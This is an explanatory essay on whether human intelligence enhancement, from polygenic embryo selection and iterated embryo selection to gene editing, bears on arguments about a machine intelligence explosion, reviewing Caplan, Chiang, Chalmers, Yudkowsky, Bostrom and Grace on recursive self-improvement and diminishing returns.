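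A rival score shows the size of the adjustment. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a preprint from the company Herasight, found a correlation-like effect of 0.355 among 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank. Its square is about 13 percent, just under the limit. After a correction for unreliable tests, and with 736 pairs of American children aged 9 and 10 included, the effect rises to 0.448, or 20 percent. The correction is legitimate if parents care about ability rather than a score on one short test, but the result then depends partly on an estimate of how unreliable the test was.

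The preprint also reports that the effect was only 12 percent weaker between siblings than between unrelated people. The earlier British twin study found that about half of the predictive power disappeared within families. Both results may be right, because the studies used different scores, and the newer one suggests that companies have removed much of the bias. However, Nucleus and Herasight have both tested their own products. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Herasight advertised a gain of 6 to 9 points and called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable.

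Scores of this kind have little room to improve. Nucleus says that its score already captures about 62 percent of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. Capturing all of it would multiply the accuracy by √(1/0.62), or 1.27, and raise the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 9 points. Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, had earlier derived the same limit from estimates of how much of the variation in intelligence common variants could explain. Going further would require data on rare variants from very large numbers of people.

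A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest, because in its view the company had not proved that it could do so reliably. Nucleus said it would appeal, and Freedom Bunker found no ruling on an appeal.

The watchdog could be right even if the 7-point figure is also correct. The slogan on the company's posters, "have your best baby", is about one child, and a small average advantage is compatible with a poor forecast for any one child. With an accuracy of 0.44 and two embryos, the one with the higher score would turn out more intelligent only about 64 percent of the time. With ten embryos, nearly a quarter of the chosen children would still be less intelligent than their parents' embryos would have been on average.

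### From a ranking to a birth

The formula assumes that the best embryo becomes a baby, but many transfers fail, and the parents then have to use the next-best embryo. If a couple has five embryos and each transfer has an even chance of success, the top embryo produces the child in about half of the successful cases, the second in about a quarter, and so on. The average gain then falls from 5.4 points to 3.0.

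Some couples have no choice of embryo. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine warns in its 2025 opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, that patients may end up with only one embryo that has the right number of chromosomes. Choosing by polygenic score can also mean passing over an embryo that looks healthier. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared choosing by breast cancer risk score with choosing by appearance, in a model based on real embryos. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking.

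Turley and colleagues (2021) add that the children will grow up in a different environment from the people whose data were used to build the score, and that many customers will not have European ancestry. Both reduce the expected gain. For a typical couple with five embryos, a gain of 2 or 3 IQ points is probably more realistic than 5.

ASRM (2025) announced in December that polygenic screening "should not be used clinically at this time", even for disease. The society ruled out choosing embryos for intelligence as outside the scope of reproductive medicine, so it did not weigh the evidence on IQ. Clinics still sell the screening. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a woman who paid about $10,000 for Nucleus to screen her embryos, mainly in the hope of a healthy baby. Her doctor said most patients who hear about the test want it.

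The wider public is less keen on selection for intelligence. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2015 in which 28, 13 and 19 percent approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* describes a more recent American survey in which nearly three quarters supported screening for health conditions and about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease. Opinion could change quickly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was about as unpopular before 1978, and that approval rose sharply after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, expects the practice to grow because parents want desirable traits, and thinks governments should consider banning it.

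Even widespread use of embryo selection among IVF patients would hardly change a population while most people conceive without IVF. About one American birth in forty follows IVF. If selection raised the IQ of all those children by 5 points, the national average would rise by about 0.13 points. This kind of selection also leaves the generation at 28 years, since the chosen child still has to grow up and have children.

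### Several generations in a dish

Iterated embryo selection would remove that wait. According to the EA Forum, Carl Shulman first described it in its current form in 2009. In the version that he and Bostrom later published, it works like this:

1. Laboratory staff make embryos from several couples, read their DNA and keep those with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells (cells that can still develop into any tissue) from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
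3. They fertilise the eggs from one chosen embryo with sperm from another, which produces a new batch of embryos.
4. They score the new batch and go back to step 2. After the last round, a doctor transfers an embryo to a womb.

None of the intermediate generations is ever born. Shulman and Bostrom thought the new eggs and sperm might mature within six months. At that rate, ten rounds would take five years, compared with 280 years for ten ordinary generations. Dairy breeders who use DNA tests still have to wait for their animals to reach breeding age, a wait this method would also remove.

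If each round added the 7.1 points gained by choosing the best of ten embryos, ten rounds would add 71. The real total would be lower, because selection uses up the variation that the score can detect. If each round gained a tenth less than the last, the total would be 46 points, which is still three standard deviations. Using their more accurate score, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds would add less than 130 points. They concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have no drastic effect within fifty years, but that combining it with eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable "very large changes".

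Inbreeding is one difficulty. A couple's chosen embryos are siblings, so after the first round the laboratory has to cross them with embryos from another couple. The second round then draws on four people, the third on eight, and the tenth on 1,024. A child of the tenth round would be about as closely related to each of those 1,024 people as people are to an ancestor from three centuries ago. The laboratory could use fewer people and accept some inbreeding, but couples who want a child of their own would be limited to one or two rounds.

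The score also becomes less accurate with each generation. Every new set of eggs and sperm reshuffles the DNA and separates some of the score's markers from the variants that affect intelligence. The score's errors also add up, because selection favours variants that researchers have overrated as well as those that help. Cattle breeders keep updating their predictions with records from new animals. Selection in a dish produces no new people to test, so the tenth round would have to rely on the same score as the first.

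An analysis of IQ in the UK Biobank, described in The Infinitesimal's post, found a correlation of −0.59 between the effects of variants in the child and the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. If that correlation is real, variants that raise a person's own score tend to make them a parent whose children score lower, and a programme could lose some of its gains in the next generation. According to the post, it is more likely that something is distorting the estimates. Either way, selecting ten times in a row on estimates that nobody fully understands is riskier than doing so once.

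### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Researchers can carry out step 2 in mice but not yet in people. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory, fertilised them and obtained fertile pups. The group needed supporting cells from the ovaries of mouse fetuses to make the eggs mature, and most of the resulting embryos died.

Researchers have completed only part of this process with human cells. Japanese researchers have turned human stem cells into early precursors of eggs and sperm and can now grow these in large numbers. As of late 2025, no laboratory had shown that it could take them through meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes, and produce a working egg or sperm. A human egg also takes much longer to mature than a mouse egg, so six months a round seems optimistic.

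A team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a different approach in 2025. It removed the nuclei from donated eggs, replaced them with the nuclei of skin cells, and induced these to discard half of their chromosomes. Of the 82 eggs, about 9 percent grew into embryos old enough for clinics to transfer, and all of these had the wrong chromosomes. Since this method uses up a donated egg each time, it would not supply the large numbers of eggs that repeated selection needs.

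The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, as quoted on the EA Forum, is that the first baby from eggs or sperm made from stem cells will be born by 2033. That baby would probably come from an infertile adult's cells, after one round. Ten rounds would put the same line of cells through ten periods of laboratory culture, during which cells pick up mutations and can lose the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Regulators would presumably want healthy children from one round before allowing two.

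### Editing many variants

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so parents would no longer depend on chance combinations of their genes. In the toy model, each favourable copy adds 0.3 points, and the average person has one of the two possible copies at each place in the genome. Supplying the missing copy at 50 places would add 15 points in one generation, as much as choosing the best of 1,000 embryos with a current score.

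But gene editing requires knowing which variants cause differences in a trait. Embryo selection can rely on markers, which are variants usually inherited along with the causal ones, because choosing an embryo selects whole stretches of DNA. Editing a marker without changing the causal variant would not affect the trait. Researchers have firmly identified very few of the causal variants for intelligence.

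Cutting DNA is also risky. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited at one gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. The edits seem to have differed between some of their cells. A Chinese court later jailed him for three years. Later experiments on human embryos found that one cut can cause the loss of a large part of a chromosome. Newer editors that change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands are safer, but a small risk at each site adds up over many edits. If each of 50 edits had a 1 percent chance of going wrong, about 40 percent of embryos would carry at least one error.

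In 2023 the company eGenesis reported that it had produced pigs with 69 genetic edits to make their kidneys safer to transplant. Fifty-nine of the edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, which is much easier than changing 59 different sequences. The company edited pig cells in a dish, picked out cells with the right changes, and cloned pigs from them. Nobody could responsibly clone people this way, but if laboratories learn to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, they could edit and check the stem cells first. Large-scale editing in humans therefore depends on much the same breakthrough as iterated selection.

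### Pearce's biological explosion

The philosopher David Pearce does not expect even these methods to produce an intelligence explosion. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he expects "designer babies" to become steadily more intelligent, but over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He calls this change momentous but "not a Biosingularity".

Pearce expects the intelligence explosion to come instead from adults who edit their own genes. They would begin with single genes and later change hundreds at a time, using software and specialised AI to simulate the effects beforehand. Each successful change would make them better at designing the next, so the gains would compound within a single lifetime. He also expects them to grow new brain cells and perhaps enlarge their skulls. He thinks people are more likely to merge with AI than to lose control to it.

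Gene editing in adults is the only biological proposal here in which the improved person also makes the next improvement, without waiting for a child to grow up. If an edit worked in an adult brain, its effect might be measurable within months.

Editing an adult's genes probably wouldn't do much, though. Many of the variants linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is developing. Doctors have begun to edit genes in patients' livers, but brain cells are far harder to reach, and an edit would have to reach billions of them. Pearce's best example is Joe Tsien's "Doogie" mice, which learned faster because they had extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor. Tsien added the copies before the mice were born, so the experiment doesn't show that adding them would help an adult.

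The Doogie mice also seemed to feel more pain. Pearce suggests that a person who copied the change could add a second one to dull pain, but he admits that such corrections would soon "snowball". Each one would need testing, and he says that controlled trials in long-lived humans would take decades and that regulators would block most of them, so he expects "biohackers" to experiment on themselves without permission. But a person who changed several genes at once and felt cleverer could not tell which change had helped, or whether any had. Simulations could replace some of these trials only if scientists understood how thousands of gene variants affect the brain's development and function, which they would learn largely from data on people.

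### Children still have to grow up

Every method except Pearce's proposal leads to a baby, and a baby's IQ cannot be usefully measured. ASRM makes the same point about diseases of old age, for which predictions cannot be properly assessed for decades. Intelligence can be assessed sooner, because children of about ten can take reliable tests. A trial would not need to be large. If parents agreed to let chance decide whether they got the top-scoring embryo or a random one, about 140 children in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. The results would still take eleven years from conception, and longer if researchers also checked for harms like those found in the flies, such as faster ageing.

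The scores are also based on earlier generations. The volunteers in the UK Biobank were between 40 and 69 when they joined in the late 2000s, so they went to school between the 1940s and the 1980s. A score based on their data reflects which genetic variants helped in those schools. Tests on today's children, like those in Herasight's preprint, reduce this problem, but the children of 2040 can't be tested yet.

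Iterated selection would still speed up the change. Suppose five years of laboratory work produced a group of children with a 46-point advantage, and they were ready to do research at 25. The gain would be 46 points in 30 years, or 1.5 a year, three times as fast as a programme that let only the top tenth of the population reproduce. The laboratory could also begin another ten rounds immediately, without waiting for the children to grow up. But it would then be selecting far beyond the range of any living person, using a score that nobody had checked in that range. If the genetic effects stopped adding up at 30 points, or caused some illness in adolescence, the laboratory would find out only after producing many more embryos with the same fault.

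An intelligence explosion would also require the children to make the next round faster, but they could speed up only the laboratory work. If they cut that from five years to one, the cycle would shrink from 30 years to 26. Even if they cut it to an afternoon, the cycle would still take 25 years, because the next children would need that long to grow up and learn enough to contribute.

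## The view that the human case counts against a machine intelligence explosion

Some writers think that if intelligent people can't make themselves smarter, we should doubt that intelligent machines will. The economist Bryan Caplan argues this mainly from what clever people have and haven't done, and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues it mainly from what an intelligence explosion would require.

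### Caplan's two reasons to yawn

Caplan wrote his Econlib post (2013) when a debate on superintelligence between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky came out as an e-book. He agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one ever came, would arrive gradually, but he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Caplan saw "two obvious reasons to yawn" at the idea, even though we can imagine a person clever enough to keep making himself cleverer.

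One of his reasons is that we don't observe people repeatedly raising their own intelligence. Adults typically get no smarter over time, whether their IQs are high or low. Even high-IQ people who spend their careers studying intelligence don't seem to. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asked. His other reason is that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. Even if creatures could raise their own intelligence repeatedly, he would expect each gain to be smaller than the last. He summed up Yudkowsky's position as "This time it's different" and his own as "I'll believe it when I see it."

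The observation seems to be correct. An earlier post on the same site, Econlib (2005), adds that in rich countries we know many ways to raise IQ temporarily and virtually none that raise it permanently. The Flynn effect shows that whole populations can gain many points, but Caplan's claim is about individuals pulling ahead by their own efforts. (Test-makers compare adults with people of their own age, so someone who improves only as fast as everyone else keeps the same IQ.)

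Several readers replied that people do get smarter, for example by learning how to study. One reader, Romeo Stevens, counted pencil and paper, computers and competent organisations as ways for people to enhance their own intelligence. These do help people get more done, but they don't count against Caplan's claim about IQ. A reader called jsalvatier answered Caplan better by pointing out that high-IQ people have no powerful way to modify how their brains work, whereas a machine with access to its own source code has one. Another reader, Carl, similarly noted that adults can't re-engineer their own genes, though they can choose an egg or sperm donor and protect their children from lead.

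We can estimate how much this reply weakens Caplan's evidence. Suppose that we start out thinking it 50 percent likely that machines could keep raising their own intelligence. If they couldn't, we would expect to see no adults raising their own IQs. If they could, we would probably still see none, because adults can't rewire their brains. Allow a 20 percent chance, though, that in such a world someone would have found a drug or a training method that worked on people. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing no such adults is

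0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

So on these made-up but reasonable numbers, a century of psychologists who got no smarter should move us from 50 percent to 44.

Machines with access to their own workings might still fail to improve themselves. A neurosurgeon can reach a living brain but doesn't know which connections to change to make the patient better at physics. A machine that can read and edit its own code might have the same problem, particularly if most of its ability lies in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The reply to Caplan shows only that the creatures in his sample never had this access.

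### Levelling off, but where?

Caplan's second reason doesn't depend on human biology. His critics mostly accepted it but objected that a process can level off far above the human range. If the first round of improvement gains 10 units of ability and every later gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before, the total gain cannot exceed 10 / (1 − r).

| Each gain as a share of the last | Upper limit on total gain | Rounds to reach 90 percent of it | Time at 28 years a round | Time at one month a round |
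| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 20 | 4 | 112 years | 4 months |
| 90 percent | 100 | 22 | 616 years | 22 months |
| 99 percent | 1,000 | 230 | 6,440 years | 19 years |

Gains shrink in every row, as Caplan expects, but the limit varies by a factor of 50. In the middle row, a human lineage would need more than six centuries to get most of the benefit, while a machine with monthly rounds would need less than two years. The machine's rise could still count as an intelligence explosion by Hutter's definition.

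A reader called Cryptomys brought up chess, which supports both sides. In 2013, cheap programs already had ratings above 3,000, while the greatest human players had reached around 2,800. Cryptomys would not have been surprised to see a program rated 10,000 within a few years. The best programs are now rated roughly 3,600, far below that extrapolation but far above the best human. On the usual formula, a player rated d points higher can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so a player rated 2,800 could expect about one point in a hundred games against one of these programs. The comparison with people is rough because programs earn their ratings mainly against each other. Human programmers were also responsible for much of the improvement.

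Some sceptics have argued that the ceiling for general intelligence is lower than this. Eelco Hoogendoorn, who sided with Caplan in the comments, thought that the brain already works so efficiently, at the scale of single molecules, that any attempt to surpass it would soon reach physical limits. That may be true of how much thinking a system can do with each unit of energy, but a machine can use more power than the brain's 20 watts.

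*Richard Carrier on the Singularity* quotes a similar argument that the historian Richard Carrier made in 2009. Carrier was fairly certain that complexity theory, the study of how much work a problem requires, puts a bound on IQ. Such limits do exist. If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. But this doesn't show how close people already are to the limit, and the work required for many useful problems doesn't grow that fast. Carrier also denied that high IQ predicts faster technological progress. The reading-group notes in *SRG 4* mention some evidence that extra ability continues to matter. Even among students in the top 1 percent for quantitative ability, differences in cognitive performance predicted differences in their later careers, but this doesn't show that greater ability speeds up progress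 for a whole society.

### Chiang's ladder

Chiang's essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* appeared in The New Yorker in March 2021. Chiang thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes "less plausible" the more we scrutinise its assumptions (quoted in Olsen, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*), but his essay doesn't try to prove that one is impossible.

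Chiang's central example is a person with an IQ of 300 who can work out how to turn someone with an IQ of 300 into someone with an IQ of 350. The person with an IQ of 350 could presumably then take the next step. Chiang asks whether we have any reason to think intelligence works this way, and answers, "I don't believe that we do." Whatever the exact numbers, he is asking why the ability to solve the next problem should grow at least as fast as the problem gets harder.

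*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang on a personal blog, objects to the size of the steps. Going from an IQ of 300 to 350 sounds hard, but 300 to 301 sounds feasible, and fifty such steps also reach 350. This works only if the steps don't shrink. If each is 90 percent as large as the one before, fifty steps add just under 10 points, and further steps never take the total past 310. The reply does say that the process needs "repeatability", but Chiang doubts that the steps are repeatable.

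Caplan's evidence is about adults who try to change their own brains, but the ladder depends on making other people smarter, which humans have done more successfully. The first step doesn't take an IQ of 300. People of ordinary ability have made others smarter by putting iodine in salt, and a couple who choose among five embryos can probably gain their child 2 or 3 IQ points.

There is much less evidence that people with enhanced intelligence would be better at developing the next enhancement. Polygenic scores depend on data from hundreds of thousands of volunteers, and a geneticist with 3 extra IQ points, or even 30, would still need those volunteers. *SRG 4* suggests investigating how much better a person with an IQ of 150 is at genetics research than a person with an IQ of 120. Without an answer, we can't say how quickly repeated enhancement would raise human intelligence, even if children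 took no time to grow up. Chiang's doubt about this is reasonable but untested, because no group of people with greatly enhanced intelligence has ever tried to develop a further enhancement.

### Knobs, compilers and generality

Chiang also criticises people who think we could make a system more intelligent without fully understanding it. He says they imply that brains and AI programs have hidden "intelligence knobs" that we only have to find. Good himself thought people would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, before they could design the first ultraintelligent machine.

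The animal experiments seem to count against Chiang on this point. Mery and Kawecki used selection to make flies learn better without knowing what any of the genes involved did. Selection may also increase something unintended, as it did with Tryon's rats. According to the blog, AI researchers can likewise improve their systems by increasing computing power, without understanding the network that results.

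More computing power could also just mean faster thinking. Chiang imagines a program as capable as an average human programmer, running a hundred times faster than a person for a year, and compares this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with one programming task. The blog calls this a dangerous way to think about something that isn't human. The comparison seems fair as a test of speed alone, since a century of average work might never produce the idea the task needs, but it leaves out the possibility that the program changes during the year.

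Change doesn't guarantee lasting progress, however. Chiang discusses compilers, which translate programs, including other compilers, into instructions a computer can run. If a programmer uses a compiler that produces fast code to compile its own source code, the new copy may run faster. But it translates programs in the same way as the old one, so repeating the process normally produces the same copy again. The improvement stops after one round unless someone thinks of a better way to compile.

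Chiang's last objection is about generality. In a passage quoted in The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, he accepts that we could probably optimise a system somewhat for every possible situation, but says an explosion implies "essentially no limit" to such optimisation. An explosion doesn't imply that, because it can have a limit. But he is right that improving at one task, such as chess, need not make a system better at others.

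In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers a related objection from the software engineer François Chollet, who had argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky compares rules for predicting a biased coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession begins with no opinion about the bias, and after M heads and N tails it gives the next head a probability of

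(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 151/227, or 67 percent. Within a few hundred tosses it does about as well as the specialised rule on the 73 percent coin, and it also copes with a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. A person is more general still, and would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. In a world with regular patterns, a general method can therefore give up little accuracy. The example gives no reason to think that people are as general as anything can be, but it doesn't show how much more general something else could be.

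### Putting "person" for "machine"

According to the Mac Observer, Chiang compares the idea of a singularity to the ontological argument, which is meant to prove that God exists from the definition of God as the greatest conceivable being. In the classic reply, the eleventh-century monk Gaunilo used the same reasoning to "prove" that a perfect island exists. If the proof fails for the island, either it fails for God too or some premise is true of God but not of islands.

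The *SRG 4* commenter who rewrote Good's argument to be about an ultraintelligent person tested it in a similar way. Suppose a woman is born by chance with an IQ of 250 and surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. The best doctors of her time can add 3 points to a child's IQ. She is better at this than any of them, so she adds 6. Her patients' children average 106, and none of them comes close to her. The process therefore ends with her, without an intelligence explosion, even though every premise of the argument is true.

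The argument fails because someone can be better than everyone else at making people smarter and still be unable to make anyone smarter than herself. This woman's intelligence was an accident, and nobody knew how to produce it. In Good's version, people built the first ultraintelligent machine, so human designers could reach its level of intelligence. A machine that designs better than they do should then be able to go beyond that level, if only slightly. Carl made a similar point to Caplan, writing that if we develop human-level AI, research and development will be "how we get there", and the same work could then continue. This reasoning doesn't apply to a person born intelligent by luck, and it would be weaker for machines if their builders had also been lucky or had used a method that could go no further.

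We can repair the human version by supposing that breeders produced the woman deliberately, over a dozen generations. She could then take over the programme and run it better than they did. But she would be in her fifties before her first choice of parents produced adult researchers, so the human and machine versions must also differ on a second premise, that a good design soon becomes a working mind. One reply to the *SRG 4* commenter suggested that both versions would be stronger if they replaced the single activity with a fuller list of what the work involves. For people, the list would include pregnancy and upbringing. For machines, it would include making chips and running experiments, so machine self-improvement might also involve waiting, though not for children to grow up.

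A third premise, that the gains don't shrink too quickly, is uncertain in both versions, and breeding can't settle it for machines. Yudkowsky argues in his reply to Chollet that we can't infer that something is impossible from evolution's failure to produce it. Natural selection never gave an animal steel bones or wheels, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, yet engineers build with both. A breeder is limited in much the same way. If a breeding programme stalled after twenty generations, the cause might be the animals' intelligence or the method of choosing parents, and only the first would count against machine self-improvement.

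### What survives

Caplan and Chiang are right that being intelligent doesn't by itself enable something to become more intelligent, since billions of intelligent people have lacked that ability. Anyone who predicts an explosion therefore has to show that the machine can change what determines its intelligence, that its changes soon take effect, and that the gains hold up.

The demand for evidence doesn't depend on the comparison with people either. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the claim that recursive self-improvement will make the general intelligence of artificial agents grow at an accelerating rate, until it causes a break in human history. According to Harris's summary, Thorstad finds this unlikely because strong evidence for it is lacking and several things could slow progress down. This position is close to Caplan's, but it doesn't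 rely on the example of psychologists who failed to get smarter.

"I'll believe it when I see it" is too strict a standard. A reader named Luke asked whether Caplan would have said the same about the first atom bomb, or would have fled Hiroshima. Nobody had seen an atom bomb explode before July 1945, but physicists had run a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in 1942 and measured how many new neutrons each fission released. They had good reason to expect an explosion because they had observed the step that would have to repeat.

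Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes the corresponding quantity for intelligence as the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves by using its gains to improve itself. Caplan's psychologists had no gains to reinvest. A breeding programme can reinvest its gains once every 28 years, but nobody has kept one going long enough to measure the return.

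## The view that machines escape the limits on human breeding

David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that the prospects for an intelligence explosion depend on the method that produces intelligence. He points out that parents can't have more intelligent children simply by getting better at having children. If he is right, human breeding shows the limits of one poor method, and machines made by a better method may not have those limits.

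### Chalmers's extendible method

Chalmers breaks Good's argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow.
3. If that happens, superintelligence will soon follow. (He defines this as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.)

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In every premise, he also assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

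He discusses human reproduction while defending the second premise. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and the improved version yields more intelligent systems. If the first human-level AI comes from an extendible method, by definition people will be able to make a more intelligent one. He therefore only has to show that the method will be extendible.

Biological reproduction is the standard way of making a human-level mind, but Chalmers calls it "not obviously extendible" because better sex wouldn't make our babies more intelligent, though he adds that genetic engineering might change this. Brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain neuron by neuron, has a similar problem, since a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still have average intelligence. But programmers can improve almost any program, and people who build learning machines can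 improve the learning algorithm or let the machine learn more.

Machine learning has turned out to be extendible, but extending it takes a lot of resources. Developers have made language models far more capable, largely by improving training and using more data and computing power. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a standard measure of a model's error in predicting text was proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. By that formula, reducing the error by 10 percent takes about eight times as much computing power.

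Reproduction is also more extendible than Chalmers suggests, if selective breeding counts as extending it. If only the top tenth of scorers became parents, the average IQ might rise above 200, but it would take 280 years. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades. Breeding therefore seems to fail his test mainly because it is slow and because people won't agree to it.

### McDermott's objection

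The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. (This assumes a scale on which "10 percent more intelligent" is meaningful, and IQ is not such a scale.) The increase would take almost 1,400 years if a generation lasts 28 years, but less than 25 years if it lasts six months. But if each gain is only half the previous one, intelligence soon levels off, however short the generations are.

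As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers points out that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance, so a fairly small difference between two people led to a large difference in what they designed. This is weak evidence because Turing relied on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers, and his computer was not better than he was at designing computers.

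In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected, like Caplan, that shrinking gains can level off. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he had defined each new generation as exceeding the last by at least a fixed amount, so gains that shrink this way would not fit his definition. This keeps his argument valid, but we can still doubt that such generations would keep appearing.

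McDermott also objects that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replies that an extendible method only has to take AI slightly beyond the human level, after which more intelligent systems could find new methods. This seems a good reply, because changing methods has often kept progress going. Computer makers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, and cattle breeders replaced progeny tests with DNA tests. But each change depended on someone finding the next method, and Chalmers admits that he has no "knockdown argument" that superintelligence is possible. He was also disappointed that none of the 26 articles responding to his paper focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks his argument may largely depend on it.

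Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion could fail in three ways. The gains could run out, the ability that grows might not bring other useful abilities with it, or people could fail to use an ability they have. Tryon's maze-bright rats are an example of the second failure. Human breeding is mostly an example of the third, since no society has selected strongly for intelligence for even one generation. Neither example shows that gains in intelligence soon run out.

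### Rewriting the part that improves

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thinks the comparison deserves thought, but suggests that the capacity of the pupils' brains might make diminishing returns inevitable, and that designing AI may differ from teaching in this respect.

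Yudkowsky had made this difference central to his case in blog posts from 2008, which later became part of the e-book of his debate with Robin Hanson. He argued that natural selection made brains more intelligent over millions of years, but the more intelligent brains did not make natural selection work any better. People then invented writing, schools and science, each of which helped them invent more, but the basic design of the brain has hardly changed in tens of thousands of years. An AI that could rewrite the program it thinks with would be different, because any improvement to that program would also make the AI better at making the next one.

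Yudkowsky expected machine self-improvement either to die out quickly or to explode, since steady growth would require the returns to diminish at just the right rate. He knew of a case that had died out, a program from the early 1980s called Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko could change its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules. It designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years running, but its improvements to itself led to fewer and fewer new ones, which shows that a program can rewrite its own methods of improvement and still stop improving.

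The two outcomes may also be hard to tell apart for years. Suppose a system doubles its ability in the first year and each later doubling takes 95 percent as long as the one before. In theory, its ability becomes infinite after 20 years. If each doubling instead takes 105 percent as long, growth keeps slowing. Yet the accelerating system becomes a thousand times as capable in about 8 years, and the slowing one does so in less than 13.

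### Bostrom's comparison of routes

In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the recalcitrance of different routes to greater intelligence.

| Route | How hard Bostrom expects further gains to be |
| --- | --- |
| Nutrition and public health | Increasingly hard, because most countries have already corrected the worst deficiencies |
| Drugs | Hard now, perhaps easier when researchers make them a priority, then harder after the simplest fixes |
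| Genetics | Very hard by breeding, easier with embryo selection, then harder once the best existing variants are in use |
| Brain implants | Very hard at first, and eventually much like AI, because most of the intelligence would be in the computer |
| Organisations and networks | Hard, with an enormous effort producing perhaps a couple of percent a year |
| Brain emulation | Hard until the first emulation works, then possibly easier for a time |
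| AI | Uncertain, but possibly very easy at some stages |

Bostrom thinks genetic methods could be powerful. Besides iterated embryo selection, *SRG 4* mentions his idea of "spell-checking" a genome by removing the harmful mutations that everyone carries, and his view that genetic methods might make the average person more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. But the children would still have to grow up, which he thinks counts strongly against a rapid takeoff. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, he suggests that enhancing people first might be the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. Even so, he doesn't expect enhancement to let us "keep up with the machines", because the physical limits on information processing are far higher for machines than for brains.

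He gives several reasons why AI might improve easily around the human level. A project might lack only one crucial insight, and leap ahead when someone finds it. A system's general reasoning might improve unnoticed while it still relies on specialised tricks, until the general reasoning overtakes them. People might also overlook progress in a system that still seems stupid, because they think the gap between a dull person and Einstein is enormous, though it is small compared with the whole range of possible minds. A machine that had just learned to read with understanding could quickly absorb a whole library. Finally, if the software came late, there might already be enough computers to run it very fast or in many copies.

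Katja Grace, the researcher who ran the online reading group on the book, was not convinced. She noted that only the missing insight would make progress easier, while the unnoticed reasoning and the underestimated machine are reasons people might be surprised by it. She also asked why a machine that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. If extra hardware was cheap and useful, the developers would probably have bought it already too. One participant replied that a machine below some threshold might be unable to use the library at all, but admitted that someone would then have to explain why the ability would appear so suddenly.

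Grace seems to have been right about reading. Developers trained language models on a large part of the public internet while the models still made elementary mistakes. But some easy gains went unused for a time. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems. The share that one model answered correctly rose from 18 to 79 percent without retraining, because the model already had the ability.

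Grace also questioned how soon a machine would do most of the work of improving itself, as Bostrom's fast scenarios require. In her example, Google's engineers make searching 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time, and its next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Improving a tool makes little difference to the speed of the next improvement unless the tool already does a large share of the work.

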